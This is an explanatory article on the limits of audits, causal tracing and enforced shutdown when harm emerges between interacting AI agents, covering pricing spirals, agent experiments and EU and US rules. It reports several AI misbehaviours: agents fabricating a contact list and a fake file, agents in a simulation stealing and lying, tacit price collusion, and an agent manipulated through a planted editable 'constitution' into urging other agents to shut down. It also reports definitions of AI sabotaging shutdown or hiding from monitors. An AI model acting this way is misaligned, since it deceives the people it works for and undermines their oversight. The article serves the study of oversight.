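# Limits of audits, causal tracing and shutdown for behaviour that emerges between AI systems

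## What are code audits, causal tracing and shutdown, and when is behaviour emergent?

Code audits, causal tracing and enforced shutdown are tools for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. An auditor inspects a system for faults, usually before it can do damage. An investigator using causal tracing works back from an outcome to its causes. In an enforced shutdown, an operator or public authority stops a system during an incident. People developed these tools for single systems with a known owner. Companies now also run AI programs that exchange messages, edit the same files and set prices in the same markets, and some of the resulting behaviour belongs to no single program. What the tools can do in such cases depends partly on definitions, because "system", "audit", "tracing" and "shutdown" each have several meanings.

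### Systems, agents and components

A model is the trained core of an AI program, consisting of its architecture and learned numerical weights. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions through which it acts. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research) makes the system the object of auditing because the same model can be safe in one configuration and dangerous in another. For example, an operator might take a model with no skill in cyberattacks and add documentation for attack software to its system prompt, the standing text that precedes every user's request, which may give the system a skill the model lacked.

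Permissions also affect what a model can do. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can still get the right sum if it has web access and finds a calculator. Sharkey and colleagues count such a skill among the system's "reachable" capabilities. By the same reasoning, another AI system that accepts requests adds to a system's reachable capabilities, so a complete list of those capabilities has to account for everything the system can contact.

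An agent is an AI system that works in a loop with some autonomy. It plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and begins again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from other AI systems by this loop, so a chatbot that only answers a question is not an agent. An operator can run many instances of one agent design at once, each with its own working context.

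A component is any one system, agent or tool within a larger set that interacts. Components influence one another through links. Reid and colleagues define links broadly, to include messages and files that two agents both read and write. Links can be unintended, as when two office assistants that belong to different employees affect each other through a shared calendar.

### Emergent behaviour

In the modest sense relevant to these tools, behaviour is emergent when interacting systems show it but none shows it alone. "Alone" means with no other system there to respond. A tester who feeds an agent recorded messages from its usual partners includes part of the interaction in the test.

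Philosophers use "emergence" for several ideas, and Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* distinguishes three. Nominal emergence only requires a whole to have a kind of property that its parts cannot have, such as the fluidity of a cup of water, which a single molecule lacks. This definition is broad and includes cases that are trivial to explain. The points of a circle have no shape, but anyone who knows that they all lie at the same distance from a centre can derive the circle at once. Strong emergence requires the whole to have causal powers that nobody could explain from the parts, even in principle, and Bedau finds no evidence that it plays any role in contemporary science. Weak emergence lies between these two. The behaviour of the whole comes entirely from the parts and their interactions, but the interactions are so interwoven that no simple explanation exists.

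Bedau makes the idea precise with a system whose parts follow explicit rules. The next state of each part depends on its own current state and on the states of its neighbours. In symbols,

s(t+1) = f(s(t), n(t)),

where s is the state of the part, n the states of its neighbours and f the rule. Anyone who knows the rule and every starting state can compute the whole system's future step by step, which amounts to a simulation. Sometimes a formula offers a short cut. Where simulation is the only route, Bedau calls the result weakly emergent. The equation also explains why testing parts in isolation can mislead: the tester observes f for one value of n, the one with no neighbours, and learns little about the others.

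Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that this condition is too weak on its own. She also requires the behaviour of the whole to be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full listing can capture it. Simulation may also be the only way to predict patternless noise, but few people would call such noise emergent.

Bedau's condition that emergent behaviour be derivable "only by simulation" is stricter than the control of AI systems requires. A joint harm that a simple formula would have predicted is still a harm that no component shows alone. The useful part of his account is that the behaviour can in principle be derived from the parts and their connections. Someone with complete knowledge of the agents, their links and their surroundings could reproduce it by running them together. For agents built on language models, one run would not be enough because, as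 Reid and colleagues point out, the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. Repeated runs would be needed to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

Emergent behaviour, by this definition, need not be intelligent, surprising or harmful. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives the example of a clock, whose deterministic parts together show the time, as its maker intended. The paper also counts the effect of a broken part as an unintended emergent effect. That usage is too broad for choosing a remedy, because a broken gear is faulty even outside the clock, and a repairer who checks the parts one by one will find it.

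Much the same happens among AI agents when one makes a mistake and the others pass it on. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. They cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Although the damage spreads between agents, a better planner would prevent much of it.

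The same Gradient Institute report describes an invented case in which a contractor asks the company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference. The chatbot forwards the request accurately, without a departure airport or cabin class because the contractor gave none. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually correct, and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. When each is checked separately, the chatbot forwards requests accurately and the booking agent mostly books the right flights. A strict reviewer could still blame the booking agent for guessing, with some justification, because whether a component is faulty depends on the specification the reviewer applies.

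Real incidents can combine the two patterns. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by a project of the non-profit Sage. OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. An investigator would be right to name o3 as the origin, but removing o3 on the second day would have left both the file and the other agents' memories in place.

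### What an auditor inspects

In the narrow sense, a code audit is an inspection of source code. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, lists it as one of six methods for inspecting algorithms in its *Technical methods regulatory inspection report* (2021). The auditor gets direct access to the codebase, or to a plain-English account of what the code does, and can learn what the algorithm is intended to do. Inspecting a large neural network's source code leaves much of its behaviour unexplained, because the code specifies how the network computes, while most of what distinguishes one model's behaviour from another's lies in the learned weights, which nobody can read like a program.

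Auditors of AI therefore inspect other things as well. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into five kinds of audit:

- system evaluations, which test what a system can do and what it tends to do
- security audits, which address theft and leaks of the model
- deployment audits, which examine who gets access to which functions, and when
- training design audits, which examine how a developer plans to train a system
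- governance audits, which look at the institutions and rules around those decisions.

They also distinguish compliance auditing, which checks a system or company against settled requirements, from evaluation, which looks for dangerous capabilities whether or not a rule covers them. Their framework includes both because AI safety standards are still emerging, so in many areas a compliance audit alone would have little to check against.

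"Audit" can mean a reading of source code, a test of a model's behaviour or a review of a company's process, and a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in another. For example, a developer can follow every documented procedure and still release a model that behaves badly. An audit can also examine a past event. Reid and colleagues use "federated audit infrastructure" to mean a shared facility that joins several organisations' logs into one tamper-evident record after the fact. An auditor who works from such a record is doing a form of causal tracing.

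### Tracing inside a network and across systems

"Causal tracing" has two meanings, which share the same logic but little else. In research on the inner workings of models, it is an experiment on one neural network. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and records its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. She then corrupts the input so that the answer changes, and puts the recorded activations back a few at a time. If putting some of them back restores the original answer, the part of the network they came from carries the relevant information. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it explains one output of one model.

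Causal tracing across several systems means finding which agent, message or tool call made a difference to a joint outcome. *Looking Forward* (2025), a work on the reliability of AI agents, uses the term in this sense. It recommends combining causal tracing with monitoring of the whole system, since outcomes can go wrong even when each agent behaves as intended. An investigator can rerun the episode with one message changed, or reason from records of what each agent received, did and passed on. Many investigations depend on logs because reruns need the other agents and their environment in roughly their original state.

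Reid and colleagues add the separate task of connecting the agent with its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. If several agents share one login, for instance, correctly identifying the agent doesn't identify anyone who can be held to account. They also allow for "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single step is decisive. In such cases, they say, an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together.

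### Grades of stopping

Shutdown can mean any of several measures, and an operator will often try the milder ones first. Throttling caps the number of actions or requests an agent may make in a given time. Suspension pauses an agent or a whole workflow and keeps its state so work can resume. Revoking access leaves the agent running without the tools or credentials it would need to do harm. Terminating the process stops the agent from running. Withdrawal from the market is a commercial or legal act by which a provider or an authority ends the supply of a product to everyone. Enforced shutdown is any of these measures when it works by technical means or legal order, whether or not the operator or the system cooperates.

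Agents can start other agents, so if the operator terminates only the parent, its sub-agents may continue without supervision. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which the stop signal passes from the parent to everything it started, along with time limits after which an orphaned agent terminates itself.

*Looking Forward* proposes interrupts that halt or adjust agents automatically when a monitor detects an anomaly, or return the system to an earlier state. On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone when a measured quantity crosses a limit, so nobody has to decide first which trader is at fault. Reid and colleagues also apply the term to rate limits on a single agent, which require someone to have picked out that agent beforehand.

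### Who is in a position to use the tools

All of this assumes that someone has the necessary access and authority. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers according to the minimum governance that binds both agents in any interacting pair.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. An example is a company's IT help desk, where agents sort tickets, send them to the right team and reset passwords. The company can inspect every configuration, keep one log and stop every agent.

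Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. An organisation may be as small as a team inside a larger firm. For example, retailers' pricing agents on an online marketplace adjust to one another's prices many times a day, and the marketplace operator sets the terms. Each retailer can audit, trace and stop its own agent, but for the other retailers' agents it relies on what the operator records and is willing to enforce.

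In open environments, no single authority has control over all the systems that interact. A personal assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, can check its owner in for a flight and deal with customer-service systems on the open web. There is no register of acceptable systems for it to deal with. Its owner can switch it off, but nobody can demand the logs of every system it has dealt with or order all those systems to stop.

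An organisation can misjudge its tier because the weakest bond determines it. A company may class its customer-service agent as singular governance, yet it controls only part of the system once a customer sends an AI browser to talk to the agent. The tiers are an analytical scheme that the Gradient Institute based on published research and conversations with industry, and they do not measure how often failures occur at each level. Those conversations suggested that in mid-2026 organisations seldom connected agents across business functions on purpose. Agents were more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, where an operator may not think to look for interactions.

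The reach of each tool therefore depends on which facts about the interaction its user must know or control, and this can be tested. A fact is necessary if changing it changes the outcome while everything the user has examined stays the same. Suppose an auditor approves the chatbot and the booking agent separately. If the request passes between them as free text, the contractor gets the wrong ticket. If it passes as a form with an empty field for the departure airport, the booking agent asks for it. The auditor's findings on the two agents could be identical in both cases, so the auditor has to know the format of the handoff. For tracing, the test is whether two different causes would have left the same logs. For shutdown, it is whether the behaviour continues after the operator has stopped everything they can.

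## Can AI systems that are harmless alone cause harm together?

The clearest case involves two pricing programs whose whole interaction can be written as one line of arithmetic. Researchers have since looked for similar effects among sellers that learn and among agents built on language models.

### The two booksellers

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a member of his laboratory had tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91.

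Eisen followed the listing and worked out each seller's rule from the posted prices. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheaper of the two. Some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook starts a round at price b, it therefore ends the round at

b × 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268b.

The price grows by about 27% a round. Starting from $100, it would pass $1 million in round 39, or in less than six weeks at one round a day. The real listing peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

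Both rules make commercial sense. The first seller presumably had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if someone ordered it, relying on its better customer ratings to attract buyers at a higher price.

Neither program makes prices spiral on its own. If the rival's price stays at $100, profnath's program sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, however often the program runs. Prices spiral upward only if the product of the two programs' factors exceeds 1, so the spiral depends on the pair. Two copies of profnath's program would instead lower the price by about a third of a percent each round.

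Eisen pointed out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A price ceiling in either one would have stopped the spiral, so a strict reviewer could fault both. The reviewer might fault bordeebook more, because its rule would start a spiral with any rival that stays less than about 21% below its price. But the reviewer would have to consider a rival that reacts to see why a ceiling matters. The damage was slight, since nobody had to pay $23 million for a book. Fast reactions between trading programs did more harm in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed.

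### Sellers that learn from the market

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. Other pricing software adjusts its prices based on the profits they earn, and economists have worried that such programs might learn to keep prices high. They often study this with a repeated game called Bertrand competition. In its simplest version, sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets every customer. If two sellers compete only once, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Neither can then gain by changing its price alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Economists call prices above this competitive level supracompetitive.

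Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose two sellers charge the monopoly price and split a profit of Π in every period. One of them could undercut slightly and take almost all of Π, but if the rival then prices at cost for ever, there will be no profit after that. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be today's value of one unit of profit in the next period. Staying at the high price is worth

Π/2 + δΠ/2 + δ²Π/2 + … = Π / (2(1 − δ)),

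which is at least Π whenever δ is 1/2 or more. Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without exchanging a word. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which tests sellers built on the language model DeepSeek-R1, starts from a general version of this result known as the folk theorem.

The theorem only shows that high prices are possible. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem does not predict which outcome a particular pair of programs will reach. Researchers have to run the programs to find out.

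In 2020, Calvano and co-authors simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program estimates how much profit each action will bring, now and later. The sellers sustained high prices without communicating. Later work, which Bichler and colleagues summarise, showed that such results depend on how much the programs experiment, their settings, the structure of the market and whether the sellers use the same algorithm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also mentions two practical obstacles: Q-learning sellers often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them.

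Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad and co-authors found that margins at German petrol stations rose in local duopolies (markets with two competing stations) when both stations adopted pricing software. One would expect this pattern if the effect came from the interaction. But a field study can't hold everything else constant as a simulation can, and stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways.

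Whether any of this is collusion depends on the definition. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* uses "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for supracompetitive outcomes that learning programs produce without being designed to collude. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because it has specific implications in competition law. The choice of word matters a great deal to a court deciding whether a firm broke the law, but less to customers, who pay the higher price either way. Experiments can measure that price without settling the legal question.

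### Sellers built on language models

Bichler and colleagues used the version of the game with identical goods to test conventional learning algorithms and sellers built on large language models. They first paired seven conventional algorithms in every combination, including each with a copy of itself. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

One of the exceptions involved UCB, a standard algorithm that favours whichever option has the highest plausible payoff, given what it has seen so far. Two UCB sellers kept the price near the ceiling, at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is marginal cost and 1 is the highest price allowed. Paired with five of the six other algorithms, UCB ended up at competitive prices. The high price therefore depended on which algorithm UCB was paired with, and someone who had tested it only against those five would have had no warning.

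With language models, the outcome depended on how the researchers connected the model to the market. In one set-up, the model received the raw price history, including its rival's prices, and set a single price every period. Two sellers using this set-up kept prices above the competitive level. In another, the model received a summary of past results and produced a list of probabilities every 25 periods, and a program used these to draw the actual prices. Two sellers using this set-up lowered their prices towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a raw history makes a high-price convention easy to recognise and maintain, whereas with summaries each failed attempt at a high price shifts the probabilities towards lower prices.

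They also paired sellers of different designs. One had the raw history, while the other revised its probabilities every period and could not see its rival's prices. The first usually kept its price high, and the second learned to charge somewhat less and take the customers. Occasionally the first cut its price briefly to win sales. Such cycles can keep both sellers' prices above marginal cost even though the prices never settle.

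*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* objects that existing studies typically test identical or nearly identical agents against each other in highly simplified markets. The mixed pairings answer part of that objection, but they still involve a single standard product and a known form of competition, so they can't show how large the effect would be in a real online shop.

The word "alone" is also hard to apply to sellers. A seller with no rival charges the monopoly price, so a high price in an empty market would prove nothing. A better baseline is a rival whose price never changes. Undercutting such a rival is profitable, so a competent seller will do it. Restraint can appear only between sellers that respond to each other. Bichler and colleagues observe that a language-model agent may pass up a profitable undercut because it predicts that the rival would respond with lower prices in future.

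### Six agents in a laboratory

Agents that send messages, share files and run commands have many more ways to influence each other than sellers, who do so mainly through prices. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six such agents with OpenClaw and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and could talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

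The team reports eleven representative cases to show that certain failures can happen, but did not estimate how often they do. In most cases, a person manipulated one agent. For instance, one agent refused to give a researcher a social security number from an email, then handed over the whole email with the number in it. It could have made this mistake without any other agent present.

The closest parallel to the booksellers is a conversation between two agents, Ash and Flux, that lasted at least nine days. A researcher had told them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. An agent with this instruction stops if nobody replies, but two of them keep prompting each other. The conversation used only about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), about as much text as a short novel. The researcher had deliberately given both agents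 the instruction that caused the loop.

In an earlier incident that looked similar, Ash and Flux seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their alarmed owner took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them to write more every few messages. Anyone looking for emergent behaviour between agents first has to check whether a person is intervening.

In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent, Ash, to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" with instructions for Ash. Ash then tried to talk other agents into shutting down, and later removed people from the server. It also passed the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. Shapira and colleagues treat this as an example of interaction amplifying a weakness, and the link did give the researcher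 a possible route to a second agent. But the weakness was Ash's willingness to obey a text that an outsider could change, and a tester could have found it by testing Ash alone.

In a subtler case, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it. They then checked by asking whoever was using the Discord account, but an impostor would have reassured them too. Each agent's reasoning already had this flaw, but their interaction added false confidence because each took the other's agreement as a sign that the check had worked.

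Interaction also sometimes helped. The same two agents had received the same suspicious request to move a file, and one had complied. They discussed the request without being told to. The one that had refused warned the other, and they agreed to be more cautious in future.

The set-up limits what one can conclude about agents acting on their own, because scheduled tasks often failed to start and people initiated most of what the agents did, unlike in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents. Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could probably fix from those that may require a different design. They include in the second group a model's inability to reliably tell instructions from data, which the constitution attack exploited.

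### Fifty agents in five simulated towns

The company Emergence AI studied larger groups. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a virtual town, each with ten agents and designed to run for 15 days. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could vote on proposals and publish posts. They could also punch each other, steal credits and burn down buildings, although the town's rules forbade it. Four towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture. A summary on the company's website, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the number of crimes in each town.

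| Model behind the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

The company drew particular attention to the Claude agents, which committed crimes only in the mixed town. Verdict, a business news site, reported that they had turned to intimidation and theft there. In the paper's breakdown, the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. That breakdown lists 237 crimes for the whole town, compared with 352 in the company's summary. One Claude agent, which had been instructed in its role description to take risks that others avoid, committed all three. The role can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with that role in the all-Claude town committed no crimes. But three crimes by one agent are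 weak evidence that living among badly behaved agents makes an agent behave badly.

Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Crimes made up 4.2% of the Gemini agents' actions in the mixed town, compared with 5.3% in the all-Gemini town, so anyone who had watched a group of Gemini agents would have expected them to commit crimes.

The biggest change in behaviour was a drop in crime among the Grok agents, from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think this is consistent with a restraining influence from more peaceful neighbours. Differences in role could also have contributed, since the mixed town had only three Grok agents, who filled three of the ten roles.

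Deception followed yet another pattern. In the all-Claude town, the researchers confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while the ledger showed it had some. In the mixed town, they confirmed 12 deceptions, none by a Claude agent. These results do not fit a general claim that mixing models makes agents less safe.

The study's design leaves other explanations open. The team ran each configuration several times but reports figures from one representative run per town, and it makes no causal claims about the models. The instructions also invited conflict. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, though it also said violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to manufacture conflict. Finally, no agent lived in a town alone. The Claude agents that Emergence AI describes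 as peaceful "in isolation" each shared a town with nine other Claude agents.

The company has a commercial interest in the result because it is developing a way to surround language models with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system stays within set limits. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Mishra, a journalist at Verdict, that language models need this surrounding layer. He also called the study early research. Results from five towns could not establish his claim that no amount of safeguards in the models themselves will be enough. His commercial interest is another reason for caution about that claim, though not a reason to dismiss the logs, which the company says it has released.

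### A forum with little influence

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that resembles Reddit, is a good place to see whether agents readily pick up habits from one another. Shapira and colleagues put its registrations in the first weeks at 2.6 million agents.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found what it calls "interaction without influence". Agents posted and replied often, but they ignored feedback, and the direction of their writing seemed to come from their underlying model or initial prompt. No agent became a lasting opinion leader. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) looked for signs of real exchange, such as pairs of agents that repeatedly answer each other and conversations longer than a single reply. It concluded that Moltbook is largely a thin imitation of a human forum, unless agents have a very different kind of social life.

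According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the most popular tenth of agents on the site received almost half of all incoming interactions. So the interactions aren't entirely random, but this doesn't show that popular agents influence the others, since thousands of agents can reply to the same account without changing what they do next.

The Moltbook findings are evidence against the idea that contact alone makes agents drift. They are less relevant to markets and shared machines, because a seller that ignores a cheaper rival loses its customers, while an agent on a forum loses nothing by ignoring a reply. Studies of average behaviour could also miss a rare event that involves only a few agents.

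### Which of these cases are emergent?

The booksellers' spiral is emergent in the defined sense, because each program's price settles at once when the other price stays fixed. The nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux is also emergent, even though a person arranged it. An operator could create the same loop by accident with two automatic replies.

The two UCB sellers are the clearest example among the pricing experiments. UCB provably learns the best available option when payoffs follow an unchanging pattern, so it would learn to undercut a rival with a fixed price. Yet two copies together kept prices near the ceiling. No such proof exists for language models. High prices between them are probably emergent too, but to confirm this, a researcher would have to show that the same agent, in the same set-up, undercuts a rival that never reacts.

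Other cases are failures of individual agents that had wider consequences. Ash's obedience to the planted constitution is one, and the extinction of the GPT-5-mini town is most likely another. According to the company, the agents in that town failed to take the actions they needed to survive. If ten copies share a weakness that would kill each of them alone, their deaths can look like the collapse of a society. The false confidence of the two agents that checked with the suspect account is a mixed case, because their check was already faulty but their mutual reassurance arose from the interaction.

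The case of the mixed town remains unresolved. To settle it, researchers would have to run the town many times, keeping each role on the same model and changing only the neighbours. They would also need to run a town with a single inhabitant, where an agent could still commit arson but could not rob or punch anyone.

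## What do existing audit and shutdown rules require, and what do they assume?

Rules that address one AI system at a time can miss harms that arise from interactions between systems. As of December 2026, the main rules on auditing and stopping AI come from the European Union and California, alongside older rules for financial trading. The EU has postponed part of its AI Act, and the American kill-switch laws are still proposals.

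### Audit duties in the European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products, have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

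Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act leaves the evaluation to the provider, but Article 92 allows the European Commission to carry out its own and demand access to the model, including its source code.

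A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one with an established safety record, or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified.

The code also goes further on interaction than the Act's model rules. Signatories have to consider possible sources of risk, including a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, so they could hardly justify ignoring interactions altogether. But the code does not specifically require them to run a model alongside those of other companies.

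The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for most such uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. Some papers wrongly describe the rules as already in force.

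Once the rules apply, Article 12 will require every high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the organisation using the system will have to keep the logs for at least six months. An investigator could use these logs for causal tracing. However, the Act does not require two companies to put common labels on the messages that pass between their systems, so an investigator with both companies' logs might still be unable to match them.

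In a few places, the rules for high-risk systems cover more than the single system. A provider's technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. Article 15 requires resilience against faults that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Under Article 72, the provider must monitor the system after sale and, "where relevant", analyse its interaction with other AI systems. According to the Act's preamble, providers should learn from how their systems perform in use, and monitoring is especially important for systems that continue to learn after sale.

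These duties could uncover a harmful interaction that has already begun. They are less likely to prevent one, because a provider could meet them without running its system together with a competitor's.

### Audit laws and proposals in the United States

California's *SB 53*, which took effect in 2026, relies more on disclosure than on inspection. It applies to frontier models, defined as those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarize for the state the risks from their own internal use of the models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to outside assessment, but the law does not require the developer to hire an assessor.

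Developers must also report critical safety incidents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they have 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident presents an imminent threat. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the bar for reporting high because it involves deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The statute also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois (SB 315) have similar laws.

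In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law is fully working yet. Under deadlines that Newsom later set, the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

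Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, had interaction between AI systems partly in mind. In his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he justified the law by citing the threat from powerful AI systems "teamed with AI agents" and Washington's failure to act. Whether auditors will examine such teams depends largely on criteria the state has yet to publish.

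*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Newsom commissioned and his office released on 18 November, recommends going much further. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the emergency services office and four outside experts. The official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists mandatory independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. It presents this as new, which suggests that the September laws regulate auditors without requiring developers to use them.

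The report's other recommendations deal with the auditor's independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. Rif Saurous of the evaluation non-profit METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Auditors would also give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

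These reforms would make it harder for a developer to influence or hide a result. But even a fully independent auditor can miss an effect that models produce together if the assignment covers only one company's model. The state's power to assign auditors would make it easier to have one auditor test several companies' models together.

Congress has not yet imposed general audit duties. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

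Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a House bill that would require security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, may soon include audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill, but that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

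### Powers to stop a system

The AI Act provides for stopping at two levels. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure. This is one of the postponed duties. The safe state matters because an abrupt halt can be dangerous, for instance if the system is controlling a machine.

The Commission's power over general-purpose models is separate and has applied since August 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine. Withdrawal can prevent new uses of a model, but as a regulatory measure it may be too slow for an incident that unfolds in minutes.

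Financial regulators had to deal with fast, interacting programs much earlier. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm in the EU that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once, on every trading venue to which it connects. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order, so it has to keep track of them before an emergency begins.

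The United States has no comparable law for AI models, but the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917) would create one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. PolicyRisk's *HR9917*, a page that tracks the bill, lists cosponsors from both parties up to 5 October and no roll-call vote. The bill will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it passes first.

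H.R. 9917 would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover companies that operate such a system, or one that incorporates it, and offer it to others through an interface or hosted service. They must also have had at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

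Companies above the thresholds would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing outputs
- end users' access to the technology
- suspend access for a particular account, user or "use pattern" that poses a risk
- shut the technology down.

The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as throttling a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving an operation to a backup. After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order the company to act in proportion to the danger. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. Breaking the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

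A covered incident could be an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, or hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor. It could also be conduct that neither the developer nor the operator intended and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Finally, it could be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

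This last definition fits a rogue system better than it fits harm that emerges between systems. In a price spiral like the booksellers', each program is pursuing the goal its owner gave it. Nobody has lost control of either program in the bill's sense, so the Secretary would probably have to wait for the damage to reach the threshold.

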